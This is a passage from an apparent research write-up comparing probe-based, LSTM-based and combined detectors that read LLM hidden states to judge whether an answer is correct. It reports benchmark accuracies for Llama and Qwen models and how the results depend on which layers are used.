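*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tested the same LSTM in a different setup and found a much smaller advantage. Its linear probe used the layer that performed best on held-out questions from the training benchmark, which was always between layers 13 and 16 of Llama's 32. Accuracy here means how often a method scores the correct answer above all the incorrect ones. After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM averaged 63.2% on seven other benchmarks and the probe 64.1%. On ARC-Challenge itself, the LSTM reached only 62.2%,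 compared with 82.2% in the original study. The two studies use different benchmarks and training procedures, but a 20-point gap on the same benchmark suggests the method is sensitive to such details.

The advantage also varied between models. The table gives the average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks over three training sets:

| Model | Linear probe on one state | LSTM on the updates | Updates and states combined |
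|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.2% |

The combined detector adds two descriptions of where the hidden state is at six layers. One assigns the answer's last state to one of 128 regions, and the other compresses the direction of each state. Only the second describes more than one token of the answer. On Llama, the combined detector was 7 to 12 points more accurate than the detector using updates alone on benchmarks not used in training. Making the LSTM larger did not eliminate this difference.

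To compare the parts, *Reasoning Errors* trained a version in which each part gave its own score. On ARC-Challenge, the directions of the states selected the correct answer 73.2% of the time and the updates 59.4%. The directions also did better on short stories (94.8% vs. 81.6%) and on completions that differed in a single expert-level fact (69.5% vs. 40.3%). The updates did better at checking claims against a piece of evidence (60.3% vs. 53.1%). The part that uses directions has less than 1% as many trained parameters as the LSTM.

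The detector can also miss information in the model's ordinary output. On three sets of completions that differed in one fact, choosing the answer Llama gave the highest probability was 5 to 14 points more accurate than using the combined detector. The detector was 18 points more accurate on the reasoning benchmarks, but it had learned from labelled answers, which the output-probability method doesn't use.

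Which layers the states came from mattered more than how many layers were used. The combined detector averaged 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks with six layers from the middle third of the network, 74.0% with all 32 layers, and 63.7% with six from the first third, hardly better than the 63.1% for updates alone. The study did not test the same nonlinear reader on a single middle layer, so it's unclear how much the other five add.

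The directions part also has no built-in information about the order of the layers. It places the six states in six fixed slots, and scrambling the slots before training would not change the information it has.
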